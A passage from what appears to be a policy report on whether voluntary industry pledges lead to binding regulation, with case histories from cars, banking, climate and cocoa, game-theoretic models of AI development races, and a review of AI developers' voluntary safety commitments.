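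Other reviews are no more favourable. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies covering more than 30,000 firms. According to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008), they found that non-participants did 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than participants in programmes that let companies monitor themselves. Part of this gap may reflect which companies joined, because pooling studies does not remove a bias they share.

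There is also little credible evidence that certifying goods such as timber and coffee brings benefits. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* counted 37 relevant studies. Of these, 14 used credible methods, and 6 of those 14 found benefits. STAP, which advises the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, reported in *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020) that certification projects typically ignore the risk that the producers who join will be those who already meet the standard.

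### What separates weak from effective programmes

Andrew King, who carried out the early study of Responsible Care with Michael Lenox, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use the power of campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance. An American example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body. King and Lenox cite a detailed history by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the government's nuclear regulator, and twice gave it an assessment of a member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This is one historian's judgement and not a statistical estimate,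 but it suggests why auditing did so little for Responsible Care. An audit probably needs a definite result to check and somebody willing to act on a bad report.

The pollution studies of Responsible Care fit the second step of the hypothesis well. Cutting emissions cost members money and mostly benefited other people, the association imposed no penalties, and members did no better than similar companies that never joined. The accident results also fit, if we accept that companies had much less reason to defect where their own plants were at stake. This reasoning could be circular, since one can always decide after a programme has worked that its members had no real conflict of interest. In this case, though, an observer in 1989 could have worked out that an explosion would cost the company itself money, while pollution would mostly harm other people.

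The energy programmes fit this pattern less well. Many of their members stood to gain from saving fuel, yet the effects were small, probably because members did not need a programme to act on that incentive. In Denmark, companies chose whether to join an agreement, but those that failed to follow through had to repay their tax rebate. Even these agreements achieved no more than 8%, and an enforceable agreement can still require very little.

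Comparisons between members and non-members also miss any pollution that a programme causes by delaying regulation. Michael Givel, drawing on the chemical association's formerly confidential documents, argues that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If it delayed a law, both members and non-members would have polluted more, and the difference between them would not reflect that increase. If no law was coming, a programme that cut emissions by 5% would have been better than nothing. Choosing between these possibilities requires looking at what legislators did.

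## Case histories of what followed when voluntary schemes failed

Legislators have replaced some voluntary schemes with binding law, in one case before the scheme had time to fail. They have left others voluntary for decades after companies missed their own targets. These cases are the most direct evidence on the third and fourth steps of the hypothesis, visibility and the binding response.

### Carbon dioxide from European cars

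To cut its cars' carbon dioxide emissions, a carmaker has to pay for better technology or sell smaller, less powerful cars, while most of the climate benefit goes to other people. In March 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised that its average new car would emit 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, a quarter below the 1995 average of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean makers promised the same for 2009. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on emission limits, the target applied to ACEA's members collectively, so a company could do little and rely on the others to bring the average down.

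The pledge included an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) shows that the European makers beat it, with 162.5 grams. But the interim target was too easy to show whether they were on course. To reach 140 grams on time, they now had to cut 4.5 grams a year, twice as much as they had managed since 2000. Instead they cut less than 1 gram a year over the next three years. An EU decision of 2000 had set up official monitoring of new cars, so the shortfall was public and hard to dispute.

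In February 2007, almost two years before the deadline, the European Commission concluded that the pledge "did not succeed" and announced legislation. Its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) also noted that cars had become much bigger and more powerful. Governments had fallen short too, since the review noted that they had done little with car taxes, which were supposed to steer buyers towards efficient models.

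The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a limit of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, with a yearly payment from any manufacturer that exceeds its target. The pledge had left open who would bear the cost. The regulation settled this by allowing heavier cars to emit more and making easier targets available to small manufacturers. Germany's carmakers, which sell many heavy cars, had fought hard over the plans with their government's support, according to Agence Europe's *Commission to present revised CO2 emission reduction strategy for cars on Wednesday*.

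ACEA's members missed their target, reaching 152.3 grams in 2008. The Japanese and Korean makers nearly met theirs a year later. The average for ACEA's members fell by 14.6 grams between 2006 and 2009, compared with 9.5 grams in the previous six years. The threat of a law may have worked where the pledge had not, but *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, also credited record oil prices and new car taxes, and the Commission pointed to the financial crisis.

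This case followed all four steps, but slowly. The law came 11 years after the pledge and took full effect only after 17. It was also late by the EU's own standard, since governments had wanted an average of 120 grams by 2012.

### Softer car fronts

In July 2001, when the carbon dioxide pledge still looked like a success, the industry used it to argue for a second pledge, on pedestrian safety. SMMT, the British carmakers' trade body, reported in *Europe backs ‘ambitious’ pedestrian protection measures* (2001) that emissions were falling by 2.5% a year and urged the European Parliament to accept the voluntary accord. Over the next five years, European makers' emissions fell by about 0.9% a year.

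The accord concerned the fronts of cars, which can be built to do less damage to a pedestrian's head and legs. About 8,000 pedestrians and cyclists were dying on EU roads each year. Carmakers had a conflict of interest because they would pay for a redesign that protected people other than their customers. They promised that new models would pass two crash tests from July 2005 and stricter ones from 2010.

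The European Parliament's *Report on the Commission communication ‘Pedestrian protection’* (2002) sets out the transport committee's objections to the carmakers' voluntary accord. A European research committee had developed four tests, but the accord would start with only two, which safety and consumer groups calculated would save 75% fewer lives than a law could. The second phase depended on a feasibility study, and carmakers could substitute "equivalent measures", which some members saw as a loophole. The committee also asked the Commission to look into free riding by companies outside the accord, and objected that the accord took away Parliament's right to vote on road safety law.

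National governments asked for a directive in June 2000, but in November 2001, according to European Sources Online, they accepted the accord as a faster route. Parliament asked for a directive in June 2002, and the Commission agreed the same month. The EU adopted one in November 2003.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)67* (2003) explains that the directive took its requirements from the accord. The directive also kept the starting dates of 2005 and 2010 and the feasibility study. The main change was that the national authorities that approve new car models would now check that the requirements were met. The Commission later had to deal with doubts about whether the requirements were feasible.

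A binding law replaced a voluntary scheme here, but the scheme had not failed, and the first crash tests were still more than a year and a half away. Parliament acted because it expected a failure and wanted its vote back. Researchers had worked on safer car fronts for over 20 years, and the Commission had abandoned several attempts at a law. The accord may have helped end this deadlock by producing terms that the industry had already accepted. That fits Schneiberg and Bartley's idea that soft schemes can become platforms for harder rules, though this can happen without a visible failure.

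### Opt-in supervision of investment banks

An investment bank that borrows heavily makes larger profits in good years, while other people share the losses if it collapses. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered to supervise the largest investment banks as whole groups, and the banks could join or leave as they liked. Those that joined could use a different method to calculate how much capital their brokerage businesses needed. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority* explains that joining also let their European operations avoid EU oversight. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers came under direct SEC supervision.

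Bear Stearns nearly went bankrupt in March 2008, and JP Morgan bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. In September, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC then closed its voluntary supervision programme for investment banks. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, said on the SEC website that "voluntary regulation does not work", because banks that could leave at any time had little reason to defer to their supervisor.

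Cox's explanation was convenient, since he had been asking Congress for more powers. But an audit by the SEC's own Office of Inspector General, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements and collapsed anyway. The programme set no limit on the ratio of debt to capital. SEC staff knew that the bank had borrowed heavily and held too many mortgage securities, but did not make it cut back. The audit did not try to establish what caused the collapse. By its account, though, the bank complied with rules that were too weak, and a compulsory programme with the same rules and supervisors might have failed too.

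Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after the programme closed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, a new council of regulators can place any financial firm that is important to the whole financial system under Federal Reserve supervision, whatever its legal form, and most large firms cannot escape by changing that form. The Act also abolished a related scheme of optional SEC supervision, although an SEC notice in the Federal Register (2013) describes new optional supervision by the Federal Reserve for securities firms that need a group supervisor to satisfy foreign regulators.

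The supervision programme was only a small part of what Congress was reacting to. House prices had crashed, the government had rescued the insurer AIG, and the country was in its deepest recession since the 1930s. Congress would very probably have passed financial reform even if the programme had never existed.

### A code attached to a law

Social media companies earn advertising money by holding people's attention, and false stories can do that as well as true ones. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed an EU code of practice, promising to close fake accounts and label political advertisements, among other things. In 2020 the European Commission found that the companies applied the code unevenly and published too little data for anyone to check their claims.

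The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including to elections, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It does not require them to sign the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, and Twitter left the code in 2023 without penalty. Since July 2025 the code has had official status under the Act, so independent auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments, and regulators can count membership in a company's favour. Several companies dropped some commitments before this took effect, including those on fact-checking.

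The result is co-regulation. The code's weakness may have strengthened the case for the Act, but the Act deals mostly with illegal content and platforms' general duties, and the EU would probably have passed it anyway.

### From binding climate targets to pledges

Every country gains when others cut greenhouse gas emissions but pays for its own cuts. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding targets that averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, with an extra 30%. But the United States never ratified the protocol, developing countries had no targets, and Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew in 2011 before any penalty could apply.

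Governments responded to this failure by softening the rules. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries must submit a target and report on progress, but they have no legal duty to meet the target. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that even if every country kept its pledge, the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century, well above the agreement's goals. Countries are meant to close this gap by making new pledges every five years. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

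Binding targets would not necessarily have done better. More countries take part in Paris than ever had targets under Kyoto, and a treaty achieves little if the biggest emitters refuse to sign it.

### Child labour on cocoa farms

Chocolate companies benefit from cheap cocoa, and much of it comes from West African farms where children work with machetes and pesticides. In June 2001 the US House of Representatives voted 291 to 115 to fund a label for chocolate made without child slavery. Before the Senate could act, the industry signed a voluntary agreement, the Harkin–Engel Protocol, and promised a certification system by July 2005.

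The companies missed that date and a later one. In 2010 they and the governments involved set a new goal, a 70% cut in the worst forms of child labour by 2020. In 2020 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, estimated that 1.56 million children were doing hazardous or otherwise illegal work on cocoa farms in Ghana and Ivory Coast. Among children in farming households in the cocoa regions, the share doing such work had risen from 31% to 45% in a decade, while cocoa production grew by about 60%.

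Newspapers and television had covered the problem for 20 years, and the US government had funded the survey. The failure was highly visible, but Congress did not revive the labelling plan. The protocol helped the companies in one respect by removing the threat of a law when one was closest to passing.

### Laws that governments soften

Germany moved from voluntary supply-chain checks to a binding law almost exactly as the hypothesis predicts, then partly reversed course. In 2016 its government asked companies to check their suppliers for human rights abuses and warned that it would consider a law if fewer than half of those with more than 500 employees did so by 2020. A survey found that only 13% to 17% met the standard. Parliament passed a supply-chain law in 2021, and the EU adopted a broader directive in 2024.

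Companies then complained about paperwork and foreign competition, and in 2025 the leaders of Germany and France called for the EU directive to be scrapped. That September the German government proposed to drop the duty to publish reports and to limit fines to serious breaches. In December the EU institutions agreed to raise the directive's threshold from companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. They also dropped the duty to adopt climate plans and postponed the start to 2029.

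A regulator can also abandon a proposed rule. CFA Institute (2025) describes an SEC proposal for uniform cybersecurity standards for brokers, exchanges and clearing agencies. Critics thought it would be expensive and would duplicate existing rules, and the SEC withdrew it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Conflict of interest | Voluntary scheme | Shortfall | Response | Time from scheme to response |
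|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, EU | Cleaner cars cost the makers money | 140 g/km by 2008 | 152 g/km in 2008 | Binding limit, 2009 | 11 years |
| Car fronts, EU | Makers pay, pedestrians benefit | Crash tests from 2005 | None yet | Directive, 2003 | 2 years |
| Investment banks, US | Borrowing raises profits, others share the losses | Optional supervision, 2004 | Collapses of 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | 6 years |
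| Disinformation, EU | Attention brings advertising money | Code of practice, 2018 | Uneven application, 2020 | Act in 2022, code attached in 2025 | 4 to 7 years |
| Supply chains, Germany | Checks cost money, harm occurs abroad | Half of large companies by 2020 | 13% to 17% | Law in 2021, softening proposed in 2025 | 5 years |
| Climate, worldwide | Each country gains from others' cuts | Paris pledges, 2015 | Pledges too weak for the goal | More pledges | No binding targets after 11 years |
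| Cocoa, US | Cheap cocoa helps the companies | Certification by 2005 | 1.56 million child workers | More pledges | No labelling law after 25 years |

A law followed in the first five cases, but only the car emissions and German cases show a measured failure leading to it. The pedestrian directive came without a failure, and no law followed when the cocoa scheme failed publicly. Visible failure therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding response, although it may still make one more likely.

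### Why famous cases overstate the pattern

The table cannot show how often laws follow failed voluntary schemes, since most of its cases are well known because a law followed. The preamble to the 2009 car regulation lists the voluntary pledges that the regulation replaced, with dates, so anyone who studies the law finds the pledges, but a scheme that fades without leading to a law leaves no such record.

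Case histories can greatly overstate how often a law follows a failed voluntary scheme. Suppose that 100 schemes fail visibly and a law follows 20 of them. If researchers hear about 90% of the schemes that ended in a law but only 10% of the others, they will know of 18 that ended in a law and 8 that did not. A law will seem to follow about 70% of failures instead of 20%.

A fairer method is to list all the schemes that existed at a given time and see what became of each. Héritier's count of EU measures can be used this way because it included voluntary accords before their outcomes were known. Four of them are easy to follow up. The pedestrian accord became a directive in 2003, binding limits on flying hours came in 2006, and a directive replaced the talks on temporary workers in 2008. Only the agreement on equal rights for people who work from home was left to employers and unions.

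Three laws out of four cases is limited support, because none of the three followed a broken promise and the EU institutions had already threatened a law in each case. Four cases from one political system are too few to estimate a rate, and the list includes other accords, such as those on energy use in heavy industry, that would also need to be counted.

Some failed schemes that look like exceptions today may still lead to binding rules. A researcher who looked at the car emissions pledge in 2006 would have counted it as a failed scheme that had not led to a law.

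### What the exceptions have in common

The climate case is the simplest to explain, because no legislature can bind the world's governments. The states that would have to accept binding targets are the same ones that gain by avoiding them, which is the obstacle Schäfer found in European employment policy. EU members, by contrast, share a legislature, and in 2021 they wrote their joint climate target into binding European law.

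In the cocoa case, a legislature was close to acting, but the children who would have benefited lived abroad and had no votes in the United States, while the companies that would have paid could lobby there. The softening of the supply-chain laws has the same political imbalance. Pedestrians and people who lose their savings in a banking crisis, by contrast, vote where the laws are made.

Some legislators also wanted binding rules before the voluntary scheme had been tested. European governments had asked for a directive on pedestrian safety a year before the carmakers made their offer, and Parliament had wanted one for longer. In such cases, the failure or expected failure of a scheme mostly removes an argument for waiting. Where no majority already wants a law, failure alone has much less effect.

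## Whether AI development is a prisoners' dilemma

Many people who doubt that AI companies can keep promises of restraint describe AI development as a prisoners' dilemma among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that presses ahead can win customers from rivals that slow down, and one that slows down alone falls behind. So each races, although all might prefer a slower and safer pace. If this is right, voluntary pledges between developers should fail unless fear of retaliation or of a law supports them.

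Dasdan takes this view furthest in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), arguing that restraint in AI is harder to arrange than nuclear arms control was, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes, outsiders can't verify limits, and newcomers can enter cheaply. In the war in Ukraine, for example, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, while diplomats discussed limits on weapons. But armies at war gain from each other's losses, whereas two AI companies could both suffer from the same accident.

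### A catastrophe that hits everyone

The earlier example of two companies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, left out accidents. Now suppose that racing risks a catastrophe that harms both companies. Let L be each company's expected loss, which is the chance of the catastrophe times the damage to that company. For instance, a 10% chance of losing 40 makes L equal to 4. Each company's expected payoff falls by L if one or both of them race.

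| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0 − L, 5 − L |
| **A races** | 5 − L, 0 − L | 1 − L, 1 − L |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 − L by racing, so restraint is better once L exceeds 2. If B races, the danger exists whatever A does, so A gets 1 more by racing too, however large L is. The game therefore remains a prisoners' dilemma when L is below 2, but above 2 it becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. If L is 4, each company gets 3 if both restrain and −3 if both race, but neither gains by stopping alone.

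The problem is then one of trust. A should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is more than 1/(L − 1), which is 50% when L is 3, 33% when L is 4 and 10% when L is 11. A promise may then need no penalty, as long as each company can check what the other is doing.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, recommended changing the game so that companies are more likely to cooperate. They listed five changes that would help: more trust, a bigger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from being the only one to hold back, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse outcome if everyone cheats. Incentives and trust reinforce each other, since a company has more reason to trust a rival it knows has less to gain by cheating.

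*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for a mutual pause to be stable. In its model, a developer that builds superintelligence alone either wins or causes a disaster, while a pause leaves things as they are. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing may value winning enormously, so the ratio of harm to benefit could be much lower and the threshold higher.

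In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every rival paused too, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. This doesn't show whether the companies are in a prisoners' dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games the players prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The games differ in whether a company would still pause once it was sure that the others had, which it would do only in a stag hunt.

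The example also assumes that one racer creates as much danger as two. Suppose instead that L is 3 when one company races and 6 when both do. If B races, A gets −3 by holding back and −5 by racing too. Restraint is then A's best choice whatever B does, so the companies need neither penalties nor trust to hold back.

### The prize for coming first

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the model that many later ones start from. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins the race, and if disaster follows, every team gets nothing.

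Suppose the leader's capability is 0.7, the follower's is 0.5, and the loser gets nothing. The follower has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to 0, which gives it a score (capability minus safety) of 0.5. To stay ahead, the leader can keep a safety level of only about 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.6 instead of 0.2, the chance would be 40%. The danger also falls if the teams are less hostile. If the follower values the leader's safe success half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4 before the follower gains by cutting its own safety enough to win.

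*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of those resources on speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

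Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result but concludes, more bleakly, that players race however large the catastrophe is. Kapelko (2026) restates the formulas in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. Suppose deploying an AI system costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, the company that comes second gets 10% of the market, and a catastrophe costs each company 100. Coming first is then better than coming second if the market is worth more than 10/(0.8 × 0.8), or 15.6, but it yields an expected profit only if the market is worth more than (10 + 20)/(0.9 × 0.8), or 41.7. If the market's value is between these figures, companies race at an expected loss. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, the second figure rises to 292, but the first stays at 15.6 because both companies suffer the catastrophe whichever of them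 causes it.

This seems to contradict the example above, in which a larger loss makes restraint possible. Tan compares coming first with coming second, so somebody always deploys the system, as in the column of the table where B races. The trust models also allow an outcome in which nobody does. Which comparison is more realistic depends on whether an agreement can include every serious rival. If even one refuses to join, Tan's comparison applies, and even a highly visible accident would not slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of a loss that no longer affects the decision.

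Dividing the prize more evenly would help. If the second-place company got 40% of the market, both figures would be 62.5, and nobody would race at a loss. Tan suggests shared gains, developer liability for harm, and verification, but Kapelko objects that all of these need an enforcer, and no enforcer exists for the whole world. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary body that would arrange for developers to share computing power and data, and would charge them a fee to fund safety research. Kapelko says this works only if the research does not also make AI more capable.

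The prize may be smaller than these models assume. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can learn from the leader's research, and that the race may have no finish line. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 5 in the example, restraint becomes stable at an L of 1. But a sudden breakthrough could put one developer years ahead, and a company that expects one will value the prize highly.

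*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure for speed into impatience, the risk a company imposes on others, and the contest between developers. Ending the contest would not remove all of that pressure, because if all the developers merged, the resulting company could still be impatient.

### Whether rivals can see one another slow down

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose progress increases both their profits and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms. A firm that stops cannot start again. If another month of work would permanently add 3% to a firm's profits and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the monthly risk reaches 3%, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm immediately sees the other's decisions, neither continues past that point, because a firm that stops knows its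 rival will see this and stop too.

When news of a stop travels slowly, a firm cannot count on its rival to respond in time, and both may race until disaster strikes. If the delay is short, both stop, but a little late, because each wants to see the other stop first. They also race to disaster if each thinks the other is probably too reckless ever to stop. At moderate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other.

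Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is a risk of disaster only when the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. For example, suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 40% a year, that a rival developing at full speed lowers them by 20%, and that safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. If the yearly risk is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research, the outcomes are as follows.

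| Yearly rate of disaster once AI outruns safety | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| 10% to 20% | Either racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above 20% | Keeping pace, but not unconditional racing |

If safety research moved at 80% of AI's top speed, the boundaries would fall to 4% and 8%, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. In the highest range, racing is no longer stable because the leader alone determines the danger. If the leader slows down, both firms are safer until its rival catches up. In the simple example, by contrast, a company that restrains itself while its rival races does not reduce the danger.

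Companies can also hide what they have built until they release it. With the same figures and a 30% yearly discount on future profits, firms facing an 11% yearly rate of disaster can keep pace with safety research only if rivals learn of each other's progress within about six months. At 15%, they could tolerate a lag of about three years. When progress is hidden, a mutual race is also stable at every level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

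### Short races, long races and when regulation helps

Fear of retaliation keeps parties to a promise only if they expect to keep dealing with each other, so the length of the race matters. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game that the companies play only once.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate developers who copy whatever strategy earns most. Unsafe developers work faster but may lose everything in a disaster. In a long race, profits along the way matter more than the final prize, and developers who work safely, or who match their rival's last move, usually come to dominate. In a short race, the prize matters most, and the outcome depends on the risk. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast:

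- Below a 33% risk of disaster, developers all choose to be unsafe, and they earn more that way as a group. They finish 1.5 times as fast, which makes up for losing the prize up to a third of the time.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, they choose safety without being told to.

Regulation helps only when the risk of disaster is in the middle range. At lower risks, rules would reduce the developers' gains, and at higher risks, they would change nothing. But Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains. If a disaster would also harm the public, treating a 30% risk of one as acceptable makes no sense, so the case against regulating low-risk races is weaker than it looks.

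A regulator would also need to know the risk in advance to apply rules only in the middle range. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore models a race in which developers choose whether to be bound. Two developers can agree to work safely, and one that refuses faces no penalty. If one signs and cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. In a short race, this worked well in all three ranges, and in the middle one it led to safer development than punishment alone. But the agreements carried penalties, so the result does not show that non-binding pledges work.

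LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled non-binding codes of AI ethics. An earlier survey had found 84 such codes. They found cooperation more likely when groups are small, cooperating takes little sacrifice, and people think failure is dangerous. They assumed that everyone who promises to cooperate does so, which leaves out the main worry about pledges, that people will break them.

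Real people do not always react to danger as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and tended to follow what their rival did. The researchers had predicted that players would behave differently under higher and lower risk, but the data did not show this difference. The results fit the Armstrong model's account of the danger of close races, but they cast doubt on the idea that greater danger by itself will make competitors careful.

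### Who bears the harm

In the worked example, L counts only what a company expects to lose. Suppose society's expected loss from a race is 50 and each company's is only 1.5. The public would strongly prefer restraint, but the companies would still face a prisoners' dilemma. Even very large damages may not raise a company's expected loss to match society's, since a company can't pay more than it has.

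Askell and colleagues expect much of the harm from AI to fall on people who neither make nor buy it, and buyers often can't tell how safe a system is. They think other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, avoid a race to cut safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. On this view, besides punishing broken pledges, binding rules can raise the companies' own L above 2 and so turn the prisoners' dilemma into a problem of trust, which pledges and inspections have a better chance of solving.

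### Disputes over who slows down

Developers who agree that they should slow down may still disagree about how. If everyone stops on the same day, a company that is six months ahead keeps its lead. If everyone stops at the same level of capability, its rivals catch up while it waits. Fudenberg and Koh's strategy for keeping pace with safety research works in the second way, so the leader bears most of the burden. If both sides prefer either deal to a race, their dispute resembles the Battle of the Sexes. By Fearon's reasoning, the longer they expect the agreement to last, the longer they will hold out for the terms they prefer.

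Another dispute is between companies that keep their models on their own computers and those that publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model costs the first group some money, but the second group can't comply because it can't recall the copies. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Han and colleagues note that strict rules burden start-ups more. A rule can both reduce the danger and enrich the leading companies, so these critics may be right even if they have their own interests at stake.

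The United States and China have a similar disagreement. An immediate freeze would preserve any American lead, so China would have good reason to insist on catching up first. Both governments could want a pause and still fail to agree on its terms.

### Races between states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. The outcome depends on how much the states fear losing control of AI, how much the winner gains, and how far apart they are.

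| Outcome | What the states do | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe far more than defeat |
| Trust | Each pauses only if the other does | Both fear catastrophe but doubt each other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear defeat more, especially when nearly level |

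Roussel and colleagues argue that growing concern about AI is making a stable pause more plausible, citing opinion polls and statements by experts. But the model depends on what governments fear, which polls of the public don't measure.

A race between countries can also weaken the rules for companies at home. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. At a summit in Paris in 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In May that year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states, but it did not become law. If legislators accept this reasoning, developers' pledges can fail publicly without leading to binding rules.

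Abiri replies that leads in AI do not last, that good rules often cost little, and that racing without safeguards makes a country less secure. Abiri cites research on environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness. The first point is weaker, because a country that slows down could also lose its lead quickly. That is a reason not to halt development, but requiring developers to test models before release costs much less than a halt.

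Abiri also argues that governments choose to see AI as a race, because the idea suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In a game of trust, believing there is a race can cause one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race makes cooperation on safety research harder and could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

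With an L of 4 in the worked example, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will do so, and race if it thinks the chance is 30%. A few belligerent speeches could lower its estimate that much. But a change of language would not stop a rival that values winning so much that its L is below 2, because it will race even when it is certain that the other side has stopped.

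## AI developers' voluntary commitments and how far they were kept

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made several written commitments, some of which cover what a company may do if a rival does not hold back. Companies write such documents partly to reassure the public, so the documents are weak evidence of motives. But outsiders can compare the promises with what the companies did afterwards and see which ones they later weakened.

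The table lists the main promises. None of them sets a penalty for a breach.

| Promise | Who made it | Who checks | How a company can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | No official body | Stop keeping them (they were to lapse once similar regulation took effect) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later more | Each company, plus outside groups that keep track | Stop keeping them |
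| Safety frameworks, since September 2023 | Each company for itself | Company staff, and outside reviewers at some companies | Publish a new version |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies, with President Trump | An auditor the company chooses, and its board | Withdraw, since no law prevents it |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Companies that helped to draft them | Nobody | Ignore them |

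### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint promises. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined two months later, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, share what they learned about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, disclose their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never trained one had fewer promises to keep.

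Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met each point. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

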